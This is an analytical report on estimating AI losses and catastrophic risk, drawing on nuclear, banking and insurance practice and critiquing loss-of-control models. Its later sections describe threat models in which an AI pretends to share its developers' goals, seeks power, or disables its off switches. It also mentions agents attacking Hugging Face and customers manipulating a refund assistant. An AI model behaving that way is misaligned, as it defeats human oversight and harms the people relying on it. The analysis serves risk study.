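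### Fitting a curve to past losses

A firm with plenty of records can also do without experts. Suppose the retailer has three years of monthly totals for undeserved refunds, which average $1,000 and usually fall within $900 of that. From those 36 totals, it knows the monthly average to within about $150. It doesn't need to know how customers talked the assistant into paying, as long as its staff agree on what makes a refund undeserved and neither the assistant nor its customers change much.

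Rare losses are harder because the firm wants to know about amounts larger than any in its records. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, offers a way to extend the curve. The analyst picks a high threshold, u, and looks only at the losses above it. Under fairly general conditions, these approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, the heavy-tailed curve that Perrier suggests for AI failures:

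P(loss > x, given loss > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale of the losses and ξ, the shape, determines how quickly the chance of a larger loss falls away. Suppose that retailers pool their records and find 50 losses above $100,000. The analyst estimates β at $100,000 and ξ at 0.5, and wants to know how many such losses will exceed $10 million:

| Shape (ξ) | Share of large losses above $10 million |
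|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,550 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 435 |

With 50 losses, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√50, or 0.2, so it is hard to tell from the records which of these rows is right, even though the highest estimate is about 200 times the lowest. Halving the standard error would take 200 large losses, and most industries won't have that many from AI for years. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes reports of AI incidents as too scarce for robust quantitative analysis.

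More records would not solve the problem if the old ones described conditions that no longer hold. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2023), reporting on an expert panel on catastrophic cyber risk, notes that cyber insurance needs constant recalibration, so practices from other lines of insurance may not fully apply to it. The Actuarial Review quotes a specialist named Berninger on how AI could increase the number of attacks. If an attacker who once managed ten attacks a week can now manage 100, the separate losses could begin to look like one event that hits many firms at once.

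A curve fitted to past losses can't account for a rise in the number of attacks. If the retailer's records cover years with ten attacks a week, an analyst who knows only the losses has no way to adjust them for 100. An analyst who has begun to build a scenario, by separating the number of attempts from the chance that each succeeds, can multiply the first by ten and ask whether the second will stay the same.

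### The most that a firm could lose

Exposure is what a firm stands to lose, whatever the cause. Suppose the retailer's assistant pays refunds from an account that holds $300,000, and staff check the week's payments every Monday before refilling it. Like the supplier's limit, the account balance caps the loss from refunds, whatever goes wrong. If the retailer could survive losing $300,000, it can know that one bad week of refunds won't ruin it without estimating any probabilities.

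A bound of this kind is often the best answer to a question about survival, but it is a poor answer to most other questions. Of two retailers with the same account, one might expect to lose $1,000 a year and the other $100,000. An insurer can't use the bound to price cover for either of them, and neither retailer can use it to decide whether a $20,000 filter is worth buying. The bound isn't a loss model, because it gives a largest loss but no probabilities.

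The bound also depends on a complete list of the kinds of loss the assistant could cause. Besides paying refunds, the assistant can send out customer records, for which the retailer may owe fines and compensation, and it may promise discounts that the retailer has to honour. Leaving out any kind of loss makes the bound too low, however unlikely that loss is. Completeness therefore matters more here than in most loss models, but the list is shorter than a list of scenarios and easier to check, because the analyst can go through the firm's accounts, contracts and system permissions instead of trying to imagine every cause. Huwyler's five kinds of loss would make a reasonable starting checklist.

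Some losses have no useful upper limit. Reputational damage could cost the retailer's owners everything the firm is worth. Losses from a general-purpose model are even harder to limit, because much of the harm would fall on people other than the developer. If criminals use the model to attack a power grid, the damage could exceed what the developer can pay in compensation.

### What goes missing without scenarios

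The event claim still holds, because experts, curve fitters and forecasters all need to know what counts as a loss, and calculating a bound requires a list of what the firm can lose. The scenario claim is too strong as a general rule, because a firm with long records of a stable process can obtain a loss distribution without describing any causes. Direct expert estimates may be another exception where records are lacking, but nobody has shown that they are accurate enough for AI. The taxonomy claim is the weakest, since none of these methods starts from a comprehensive, validated classification of threats.

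A firm that has only an estimate of its total losses will still have trouble deciding how to reduce them. *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* suggests comparing safeguards by asking experts directly how much each one reduces the risk. That works for choosing one safeguard from several, but to judge two together, someone still has to work out whether they would fail independently, as with the retailer's two filters.

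SaferAI's models can also show where attackers tend to fail. The modellers compare the stages of an attack by the logarithm of each stage's chance of success. In the ransomware baseline, the stage with a 50% chance accounts for this share of the attackers' difficulty:

ln(0.50) / ln(0.064) ≈ 25%

A stage with a 90% chance accounts for only 4%. Without AI, attackers in this model had more trouble gaining administrator rights than moving between computers on the network, but with the best AI systems of late 2025, moving between computers was harder. These figures depend on the experts' estimates, but a defender who trusted them would have a reason to move money from one safeguard to another. A direct estimate of total damage would have gone up without giving the defender that reason.

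Scenarios also make a model easier to audit. Suppose the retailer expects to lose $78,000 and loses $600,000. If its model has four rows, it can check whether leaks were more frequent or more costly than expected, or whether the loss fitted none of the rows. If an expert gave it the $78,000 as a single figure, it can't tell whether the expert had considered leaks. Fabien accepts much of this and supports asking experts to explain their forecasts, with explicit models if they like, because that makes the forecasts easier to audit. Fabien and SaferAI disagree about whether such a model should produce the final number or only inform the person who gives it.

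Scenarios may still be useful for risks that are too uncertain for a useful numerical estimate. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, recommends quantitative estimates where modelling is possible, partly because they show whether a safeguard makes harm less likely or less severe. Where the error bars would be unacceptably large, it recommends systematic modelling based on scenarios or sources of risk to identify possible harms and convey how serious the risk is.

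## How have nuclear power, banking and insurance handled incomplete lists?

In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford site, where the company ran plutonium reactors for the US government, proposed calculating the chance of a reactor disaster by estimating the chance of each small failure in the chain leading to it and combining the results. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history published by the US nuclear regulator, reports that the attempt failed partly because staff struggled to imagine all the possible paths to failure. General Electric admitted defeat in 1964. Soon afterwards a contractor produced figures for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated reactors. They ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ accidents a year, and the lowest implies one accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC blamed the error on the difficulty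 of estimating failures that share a cause.

The AEC tried again in 1972 with the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). Norman Rasmussen, the MIT professor who led it, warned that the results might be quite inaccurate. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who had recruited him, answered that they might have to learn by trying. If Huwyler's claim held for reactors, the AEC would have learned very little from the study.

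### What the Reactor Safety Study found

More than 50 people worked on the study for about three years. They examined two reactors, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, to find every accident sequence that mattered. They traced the sequences with event trees and used fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail.

The event trees kept the list manageable, as a simplified case shows. After a pipe breaks, four things can each work or fail: the electricity supply, the emergency cooling, the system that cleans radioactive material from the air, and the containment building. That gives 2⁴ = 16 possible outcomes. If everything else depends on electricity, the eight outcomes without it become one, which leaves nine. The analysts could then drop outcomes that were harmless or extremely unlikely.

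The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks contributed more to the risk. It also revealed a weak point at Surry, which led the operator to change an inspection procedure. According to *Technical Staff Analysis Report Summary* (Jaffe, 1979), written for the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, the change made one major type of accident 20 times less likely.

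The team achieved this with a list that had obvious gaps. Bartel notes that the study covered only events starting inside the plant, and only while the reactor ran at full power. The team nearly left out fires too. In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and damaged 628 cables important to safety. The team then added an estimate for such fires in an appendix.

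### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress, the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), appointed seven experts to review the study, with the physicist Harold Lewis as chairman. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that an event tree or fault tree can never be mathematically complete. They asked instead whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that any omitted contributions to risk were small. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk.

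Under that test, completeness depends on the size of the omitted risk, which an analyst can sometimes estimate. Suppose the team had dropped 1,000 sequences, each with a chance of 1 in 100 million a year. Together they would add 1 in 100,000 a year, a fifth of the study's figure for core melts, so the study would still pass the test. Lewis and colleagues had no reason to doubt the team's assurance that its known omissions were small in total, although they had not checked the sum themselves.

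The members disagreed about how much accident sequences nobody had thought of might add to the risk. Some had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Others pointed out that no new sequence had doubled the estimated risk since 1975, and that several hundred reactor-years of operation should have produced warning signs of any important accident the study had missed. They concluded that unknown sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor but not by ten. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever justify high confidence in a figure so far below what experience had established.

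The absence of melts was only weak evidence that the study's figure was right. Even if the true rate were 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, ten times the study's figure, there would be an 82% chance of no melts in 400 reactor-years. The warning signs were better evidence because they should be much more common than melts.

The reviewers were harsher about the numbers. The analysts had given their results an uncertainty factor of five, which the reviewers considered too small, though they couldn't say what the factor should be or whether the central estimate was too high or too low. The analysts had also extended results from two reactors to about 100 without estimating how much uncertainty this added. They made some allowance for the population and weather around each site, but reactors also differ in design. One automatic pump control cut the calculated chance of one kind of melt by a factor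 of ten, and many reactors didn't have it.

Another fault was a "smoothing" procedure that Lewis and colleagues called "plain wrong". The study's analysts sorted releases of radioactivity into categories by size, then added to each category 10% of the probability of its neighbours. A category with a probability of 1 in a million would become 11 times as likely if it had a neighbour with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

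On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not consider the overall risk figure reliable. In the same statement it supported wider use of the method. Staff could use it to rank accident sequences or compare two designs, but they could not base a decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, because it showed only whether the valve was receiving power. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Water escaped for more than two hours and part of the core melted. Jaffe found that even 100 minutes into the accident,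 closing a second valve and keeping up the pressure could have prevented most of the damage.

Whether the Reactor Safety Study had included this accident depends on how narrowly one describes the accident. The study discussed a stuck relief valve, used experience with real valves to estimate how often one would stick, and warned that operators would have to act to prevent a melt. But it contained no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed, and it hadn't examined a reactor from the same manufacturer. A row called "small leak" was enough to identify the source of danger, but anyone training operators needed a more detailed account of how the accident could unfold.

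Jaffe concluded that accidents of this kind "should have been expected", and that the regulator and the industry had kept concentrating on large pipe breaks. Hardly anyone acted on the list, even though it was good enough to use.

The study was right that such accidents would harm few people outside the plant, and it gave them little emphasis for that reason. But the staff estimated the cost at about $1 billion to $1.9 billion if the owner repaired the reactor, and up to $3 billion if it built a new one. A scenario that is minor in a model of public health can therefore be ruinous in a model of the owner's losses. An AI developer that borrows a scenario set from a regulator, or an insurer that borrows one from a developer, should check which losses the set was meant to cover.

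The accident restored the study's reputation. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* cautions that this outcome has led histories of the method to make its success seem inevitable when it was not. One accident that resembled a prediction is encouraging evidence for the list of scenarios, but it does little to show whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right.

### How nuclear analysts treat gaps now

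Today's nuclear analysts have standard lists of starting events, such as leaks of different sizes and the loss of outside power, and decades of plant records for estimating how often they happen. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855), NRC guidance by Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), explains that modelling every starting event separately would make a model unmanageable. Analysts therefore group events and give each group characteristics at least as bad as those of any member. This covers variants that nobody has listed separately, but the resulting estimate is usually somewhat too high.

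For a known gap, the guidance starts with the decision the model has to support. For example, a plant's operator may not have studied accidents during shutdown. If the operator wants to change a rule that applies only at full power, the gap doesn't matter. If the gap might matter, the operator can fill it, bound its effect with a pessimistic calculation, or narrow the proposed change so that it no longer affects shutdown. Some hazards can be left out without any calculation, such as avalanches at a desert site.

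A firm can use the same procedure for AI. Suppose the retailer has no scenario for its assistant giving wrong advice about batteries, and is deciding whether to raise the refund cap from $500 to $1,000. The missing scenario doesn't affect that decision, but it would matter a great deal if the retailer were deciding whether to let the assistant answer safety questions.

Lewis and colleagues wanted analysts to study warning signs as they appeared, and the NRC began a programme to do this in 1979. Its analysts take a real incident, mark the affected equipment as failed in the plant's model, and calculate how close the plant came to core damage. The retailer could do the same with its two filters. About one attack a year gets past the first, and the second normally has a 90% chance of stopping it. If the second filter breaks for a week, the chance of a leak that week is about 1 in 52, or 2%,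 instead of 0.2%. The retailer can learn from that week even if no records leak. A near miss that isn't in the model is even more useful, because it reveals a missing scenario before that scenario causes a loss.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the emergency generators started. The plant was designed for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, but one of roughly 14 metres then flooded the generators and led to core melts in three reactors.

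Analysts had already considered this kind of event. The Reactor Safety Study had identified the loss of all power as important, and Bartel notes that in 1990 the NRC had analysed accidents caused by earthquakes and floods. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but had not yet acted on the result. TEPCO knew of the scenario but had in effect given it too low a probability, and a better taxonomy would not have corrected that mistake.

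Fukushima exposed a gap in analysts' models, which normally covered one reactor at a time. If three reactors each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down in a year and fail independently, all three will melt down in the same year once in 8 trillion years on average. But the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima didn't fail independently, because the same tsunami hit them all. Firms that use the same AI model can also suffer losses from a shared cause, and modelling each firm's losses separately won't reveal that risk.

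The accident also shows how much a frequency depends on what counts as one event. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three units at Fukushima as five meltdowns gives one in 2,900 reactor-years, while counting Fukushima as one accident gives one in about 4,800. Both rates are reasons to distrust the study's figure as a guide to reactors in general, but neither is a fair test of a study of two American reactors, since Chernobyl in particular had a very different design.

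### Banks kept the categories and dropped the models

Banking comes closest to the order of work that Huwyler recommends. In 2004 the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards for bank capital, published a taxonomy of operational losses, which are losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. It has seven event types:

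- internal fraud
- external fraud
- employment practices and workplace safety
- clients, products and business practices
- damage to physical assets
- business disruption and system failures
- execution, delivery and process management

With these categories in place, a bank could ask its supervisor to let it set its capital using its own model. The model had to estimate the loss the bank would exceed in only one year in 1,000, but the bank needed only five years of its own loss records, or three at first. The bank supplemented these records with other banks' losses, an assessment of its controls, and scenarios. In a typical scenario workshop, managers might judge that a rogue trader would cost the bank €500 million once in 50 years. Managers at a similar bank might say once in 200 years, and nobody could prove either estimate wrong.

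In 2017 the Basel Committee abolished these models. It said that capital for operational risk had proved too low at some banks during the financial crisis, and that losses from misconduct and poor controls had shown how hard such risks are to model. In an earlier consultation it had also called the models too complex and said that banks' practices varied so much that no one could compare the results.

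In 2014 Bank of America agreed to a $16.65 billion settlement with the US authorities, largely over the sale of mortgage securities. Such misconduct losses fit under "clients, products and business practices", a category that had been on the list for ten years, yet the models did not predict the size of the loss. This is strong evidence against treating good categories as a sign of a good estimate, and Huwyler's test of 133 incidents could not have detected the problem.

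The replacement contains no scenarios. A bank first calculates its business indicator, a measure based mainly on income. It takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the amount from €1 billion to €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. A multiplier then adjusts this business component (BIC) for past losses, using a loss component (LC) equal to 15 times the bank's average yearly loss over ten years:

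Multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

A bank with a business indicator of €2 billion has a business indicator component of €120 million + €150 million = €270 million. If it has lost €18 million a year on average, its loss component is also €270 million, so the multiplier is 1 and the bank holds €270 million. If its losses had been twice as high, the multiplier would be 1.24 and the bank would hold about €335 million. National regulators may fix the multiplier at 1, as the EU and the UK have chosen to do, in which case past losses don't affect how much the bank holds.

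The formula is easy to check and hard to manipulate, which is what a supervisor of many banks needs, but it cannot show whether a new activity is dangerous. A bank that starts letting an AI agent approve loans will need no more operational risk capital until its income or recorded losses change. Banks therefore still use scenarios in stress tests and internal planning. They also still sort their losses into the seven event types, even though the models those categories were meant to support are no longer in use.

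AI regulators couldn't simply copy the formula, because the Basel Committee had years of loss data from many banks to help it choose the percentages. Someone would first have to collect comparable data on losses from AI.

### Simulated storms and missing floods

Property insurers used to estimate hurricane losses mainly from past claims. In 1992 Hurricane Andrew caused insured losses of about $15 billion in the United States and bankrupted several insurers. Afterwards the industry turned to catastrophe models, which a few specialist firms had begun to sell in the late 1980s.

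A catastrophe model contains an event set, often tens of thousands of simulated storms. Modellers fit distributions to the historical record for features such as a storm's track, central pressure and forward speed, then draw new combinations from them. For each storm, the model calculates the wind at every insured building, the resulting damage, and the share the insurer would pay. Each storm also has a yearly frequency, so the event set is a very long version of Kaplan and Garrick's list of triplets. Because the storms are drawn from distributions, modellers don't have to think of each one, and the set can include storms worse than any on record.

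The method fills gaps within a peril but can't add a peril that the modellers left out. The main commercial models of Japanese earthquakes did not include tsunamis in March 2011. There was also no widely used model of Thai flooding when floods later that year submerged industrial estates full of foreign-owned factories and cost insurers more than $10 billion.

Insurers could use the models they had without waiting for a model of every peril, as long as they kept track of the perils left out. Many now keep a register of these perils and add an amount for each, which they may base on past claims, a simple scenario or the total sum insured in the area. This is a practical version of the "other" row, and it works best for dangers that have been identified but not modelled.

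### Events not in data

European insurers also have to allow for dangers they haven't named. Under Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers since 2016, the money an insurer sets aside for future claims must reflect the average over all possible outcomes. An average of past claims will usually be too low, because the worst outcomes haven't happened yet. Actuaries correct for this by adding an allowance for "events not in data" (ENIDs).

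One common method assumes that the records show only the lower part of the full distribution, for example everything below the 99th percentile. If losses follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve in which the logarithm of the loss is bell-shaped, the actuary multiplies the recorded average by:

Uplift = p / Φ(z − σ)

Here p is the share of outcomes that the records are supposed to represent, σ is the spread of the logarithm, Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point, and z is the point with a share p below it. For p = 99% and σ = 1, z is 2.33 and the uplift is 0.99 / 0.908 = 1.09, so the insurer adds 9%. Other assumptions give very different answers:

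| Spread (σ) | 1-in-100 outcome, compared with the median | Added if records stop at the 98th percentile | At the 99th | At the 99.5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 times | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 10 times | 15% | 9% | 6% |
| 2 | 105 times | 88% | 58% | 39% |

The choice of percentile barely matters for a steady line of business such as car insurance, but it matters a lot for a new risk with a wide spread, where the actuary has no good way to choose. The method also assumes that the missing losses follow the same curve as the recorded ones. The AI supplier that had overlooked mass refunds needed to multiply its expected loss by 3.7, a larger factor than any entry in the table would give, because the missing event was unrelated to the fraud, theft and outages in its model.

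Insurers who set an ENID allowance therefore acknowledge incompleteness and assign it a number. The allowance at least grows with the spread of the losses, unlike Huwyler's reserve for unmodelled issues.

### How insurers treat AI

Many older policies don't mention AI, so an insurer may already cover AI losses without having priced them. In 2025 some insurers began to remove that cover. W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time.

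An insurer can deal with an incomplete list by excluding all AI losses, including those from scenarios nobody has imagined. The insurer then doesn't need to estimate how often they happen or what they cost, but the policyholder still has the risk. The two also have to agree on what counts as an AI loss. If the retailer's assistant makes a mistake because of a faulty price feed, they could argue for years about whether the assistant caused the loss.

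Insurers worry most about accumulation, in which a single failure causes many losses. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could pay for a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not for a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

Other insurers sell cover designed for AI, usually by defining the insured event narrowly. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian firm, launched a policy with Lloyd's underwriters in 2025 for claims that arise when a system performs worse than expected. An underwriter can price part of this risk by testing the system. Suppose a model makes 60 errors in 2,000 representative cases, a rate of 3%. The standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, so a true rate above 5% is very unlikely. An insurer could then promise to pay if the rate goes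 above 5% next year. The insurer needs a clear definition of an error but doesn't need to list what causes errors. The estimate fails if next year's cases differ from the test cases or the developer changes the model.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, works more as Huwyler would like. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, groups requirements under six headings, including security, safety and reliability, and the company links insurance to an audit against those requirements. The headings help the insurer check a customer's safeguards and ask every customer the same questions, but they don't show how often losses occur.

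Insurers do use scenarios to model accumulation. Cyber modellers already simulate events such as the failure of a large cloud provider, and CyberCube and Munich Re surveyed security professionals about AI to inform models of this kind. Insurers seldom publish how they set prices, so outsiders can't tell how many use a scenario set for AI or how much weight they give it. Their disclosures suggest that they use a mixture of tests, narrow definitions, payout limits and exclusions, none of which has required a complete taxonomy.

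### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI modellers can adopt good working practices from the three fields, though the fields' numbers are harder to transfer. Modellers can rank risks before they trust an estimate of total risk, study near misses, keep a register of what the model omits and add an allowance for the omitted risks.

A reactor keeps roughly the same design for decades, so a valve's record in 1990 helps to predict its behaviour in 2000. Developers may replace an AI model within months, and analysts cannot take one apart as they would a reactor. Touzet and colleagues point out that engineers design a plant from parts whose functions they understand, whereas developers "grow" an AI model from data and computing power and have no full blueprint of its logic. Their survey of five industries, including nuclear power and finance, found that all five combine probabilities with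 firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Such guarantees are difficult for AI because the models are opaque, but a retailer can still guarantee some things outside the model, such as a cap on refunds.

Such caps partly make up for the lack of physical limits. A hurricane can draw only so much energy from a warm ocean, so a catastrophe modeller can exclude a storm with winds of 1,000 miles an hour. No comparable physical limit applies to the number of customers an AI agent can defraud. That number is limited by the agent's permissions, its budget and how many systems it can reach, and each of these can change within hours.

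AI systems have only a few years of history, while American hurricane records go back to 1851. But a popular assistant may hold more conversations in a day than a bank has operational losses in a century, so developers can learn quickly about common failures. They still have little data on failures that affect every user at once, because a million conversations with the same model count as only one trial for that kind of failure.

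Finally, thieves look for weak points, unlike hurricanes, and banks have long experience of fraudsters who change their methods when a control blocks them. The Reactor Safety Study assigned no probability to sabotage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and the US government agreed in 2002 to share the largest losses so that insurers would offer the cover again. Nuclear engineers' methods carry over reasonably well to accidents involving AI, such as mistaken prices or invented policies. They carry over less well to attacks, because last year's frequencies partly reflect what attackers had not yet tried, and publishing a list of defended routes may help attackers choose another.

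## Can scenario models estimate catastrophes that have never happened?

People who model the loss of human control over AI have no past catastrophe to compare their estimates with, whereas reactor engineers have a handful of core melts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that loss-of-control scenarios also lack a baseline like the one for ransomware. They lack one because nobody could lose control of AI before it existed.

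It is also hard to say what would count as a catastrophic loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two definitions. The EU's Code of Practice refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition is stricter and requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 arguably meet the first definition but not the second, because the loss of control did not last. An analyst could therefore start counting events under the first definition but would still have none under the second.

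### A fault tree without probabilities

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one kind of disaster. In their scenario, people build an AI that can improve itself, and it becomes far more intelligent than humans in every respect and then causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

- Superintelligence through repeated self-improvement is possible.
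- People build an AI that can start the process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not adopt safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The lower branches break some of these conditions into more specific causes, and many of these branches end in a node labelled "other". These nodes cover unknown ways of meeting the six conditions, but not catastrophes that could happen without them. For example, if thousands of ordinary AI systems gradually took over decisions from people, without any system improving itself, the tree would not cover the resulting disaster.

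Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the values too uncertain. They were also unsure how some branches fit together. For example, developers might build four kinds of safety measure into an AI before it starts to improve itself, and take more measures while it does so. Nobody knew whether one working measure would be enough or all of them had to work, so Barrett and Baum labelled the junctions "AND/OR?".

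Suppose that there are five measures in total and that each fails half of the time, independently. The chance of ending up with unsafe goals is then:

If one working measure is enough: 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

If every measure has to work: 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

The inputs are the same in both cases. Barrett and Baum suggest that an analyst could give each version of the tree a probability, but the combined answer would depend mainly on those probabilities. Finding out which measures are necessary would help much more than better estimates of how often each one fails.

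### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did put numbers on a chain of events. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave six premises about what will happen by 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
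| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%. Using low and high probabilities for the premises moved the original figure between about 1% and 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied from 1% to 10% depending on mood and on which considerations seemed important that day.

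Another reviewer put the probability at 30% using the same six-step argument, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. Most of the gap comes from two premises. The reviewer gave 75% instead of 40% to the difficulty of building safe systems, and 80% instead of 40% to great damage growing into a complete loss of human power. Changing only those two figures would raise Carlsmith's estimate to 19%. Splitting the argument into steps helps locate disagreements like this one, but there is no record of past catastrophes to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

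### A simulation up to 2070

Analysts have also tried Monte Carlo simulation. For a 2024 course project, *A Monte Carlo Simulation for estimating the risk of loss of control*, Francesca Gomez weighed an AI model's dangerous capabilities against its protective measures. A preprint posted in June 2026 combines a simulation with a bow-tie diagram, which shows causes on the left, the feared event in the middle and consequences on the right. Barriers on each side may stop the causes or limit the harm.

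The preprint has six threats. For each, the modellers multiplied the chance that the threat arises by the chance that every barrier against it fails. They then added up the six results. With their most likely values, the calculation is:

| Threat | Chance that it arises | Chance that every barrier fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself repeatedly | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
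| AI only pretends to share its developers' goals | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI disables its off switches | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People use AI as a weapon | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

The total is 12.4% before rounding. The modellers gave each input a range and ran 1,000 simulations, which gave a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. If the inputs are independent, almost the same central figure, 12.9%, can be worked out by hand by multiplying the averages of the input ranges for each threat and adding the results.

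The simulation therefore adds only the interval, which is misleadingly narrow. The model draws its 23 inputs on this side of the diagram independently, so high values for some usually cancel low values for others. The result is 4% with every input at the bottom of its range and 30% with every input at the top. Those extremes are unlikely, but someone who is too optimistic about one safeguard may well be too optimistic about the rest. In the modellers' own sensitivity test, changing only the chances that the threats arise moved the result between 8.2% and 17.9%.

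The inputs are judgements, and some are based on evidence that has little to do with what they estimate. For the 15% chance of repeated self-improvement, the modellers cite Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise, the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI whose goals conflict with ours, and a survey about when AI will match humans. None of these is an estimate of self-improvement. For the 60% chance that containment fails, they rely partly on role-playing games in which a person playing an AI tried to talk a guard into releasing it. They acknowledge that many of the figures for barriers have no direct source.

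They also report that their result agrees with expert estimates, but this is not independent confirmation because they drew their inputs from the same small literature, including Carlsmith and Ord.

The six threats also overlap. An AI could pretend to share its developers' goals, acquire resources and then disable its off switches in a single catastrophe. In Carlsmith's argument, power-seeking is one step in a chain, whereas the preprint treats it as a separate route to catastrophe. To decide whether to multiply or add the probabilities, modellers need a description of how the events follow one another, which the names of the threats don't provide.

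The right side of the diagram shows six consequences: infrastructure collapse, economic breakdown, resource shortages, permanent non-human values, human disempowerment or extinction, and cascading global failures. The modellers report an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 if people lose control, but their formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Removing that factor gives about 14, which is off the scale because the model adds the scores of consequences that can happen together. The 1.85 therefore does not support their conclusion that safeguards would contain most of the harm after a loss of control.

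### The objection to multiplied steps

Models that multiply the probabilities of many steps are open to what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes its three parts. People don't raise their probabilities for later steps enough when they suppose the earlier ones have happened. They forget routes that bypass a step. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps makes almost anything look unlikely.

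In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith's 5% estimate. Someone who gives every step a probability of about 50% will get 1 in 64 from six steps and 1 in 8 from three, whatever the topic. Soares suspects that this effect explains much of Carlsmith's result. Soares's own probabilities for a three-step version are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Quick guesses for the six-step version gave 69%, so the number of steps made some difference even though Soares was watching for the problem.

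A small example shows the effect of correlation. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three steps, and that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. An analyst who considers any one step separately will correctly give it 50%, but multiplying these figures gives the wrong total:

Ignoring the shared cause: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

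Including it: 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

If a forgotten route also leads to catastrophe in 10% of the remaining cases, the total rises to about 43%, more than three times the first answer.

The usual reply is that the error comes from the estimates, not the multiplication. If the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step has an 82% chance and the third, given both, has 89%. Multiplying these by the first step's 50% gives the correct answer, 36.5%. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional in this way. But Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that people can say they are assuming the earlier steps without adjusting their later estimates enough. He was criticising a five-step estimate of 2.6% by a blogger who had explicitly claimed to avoid the fallacy.

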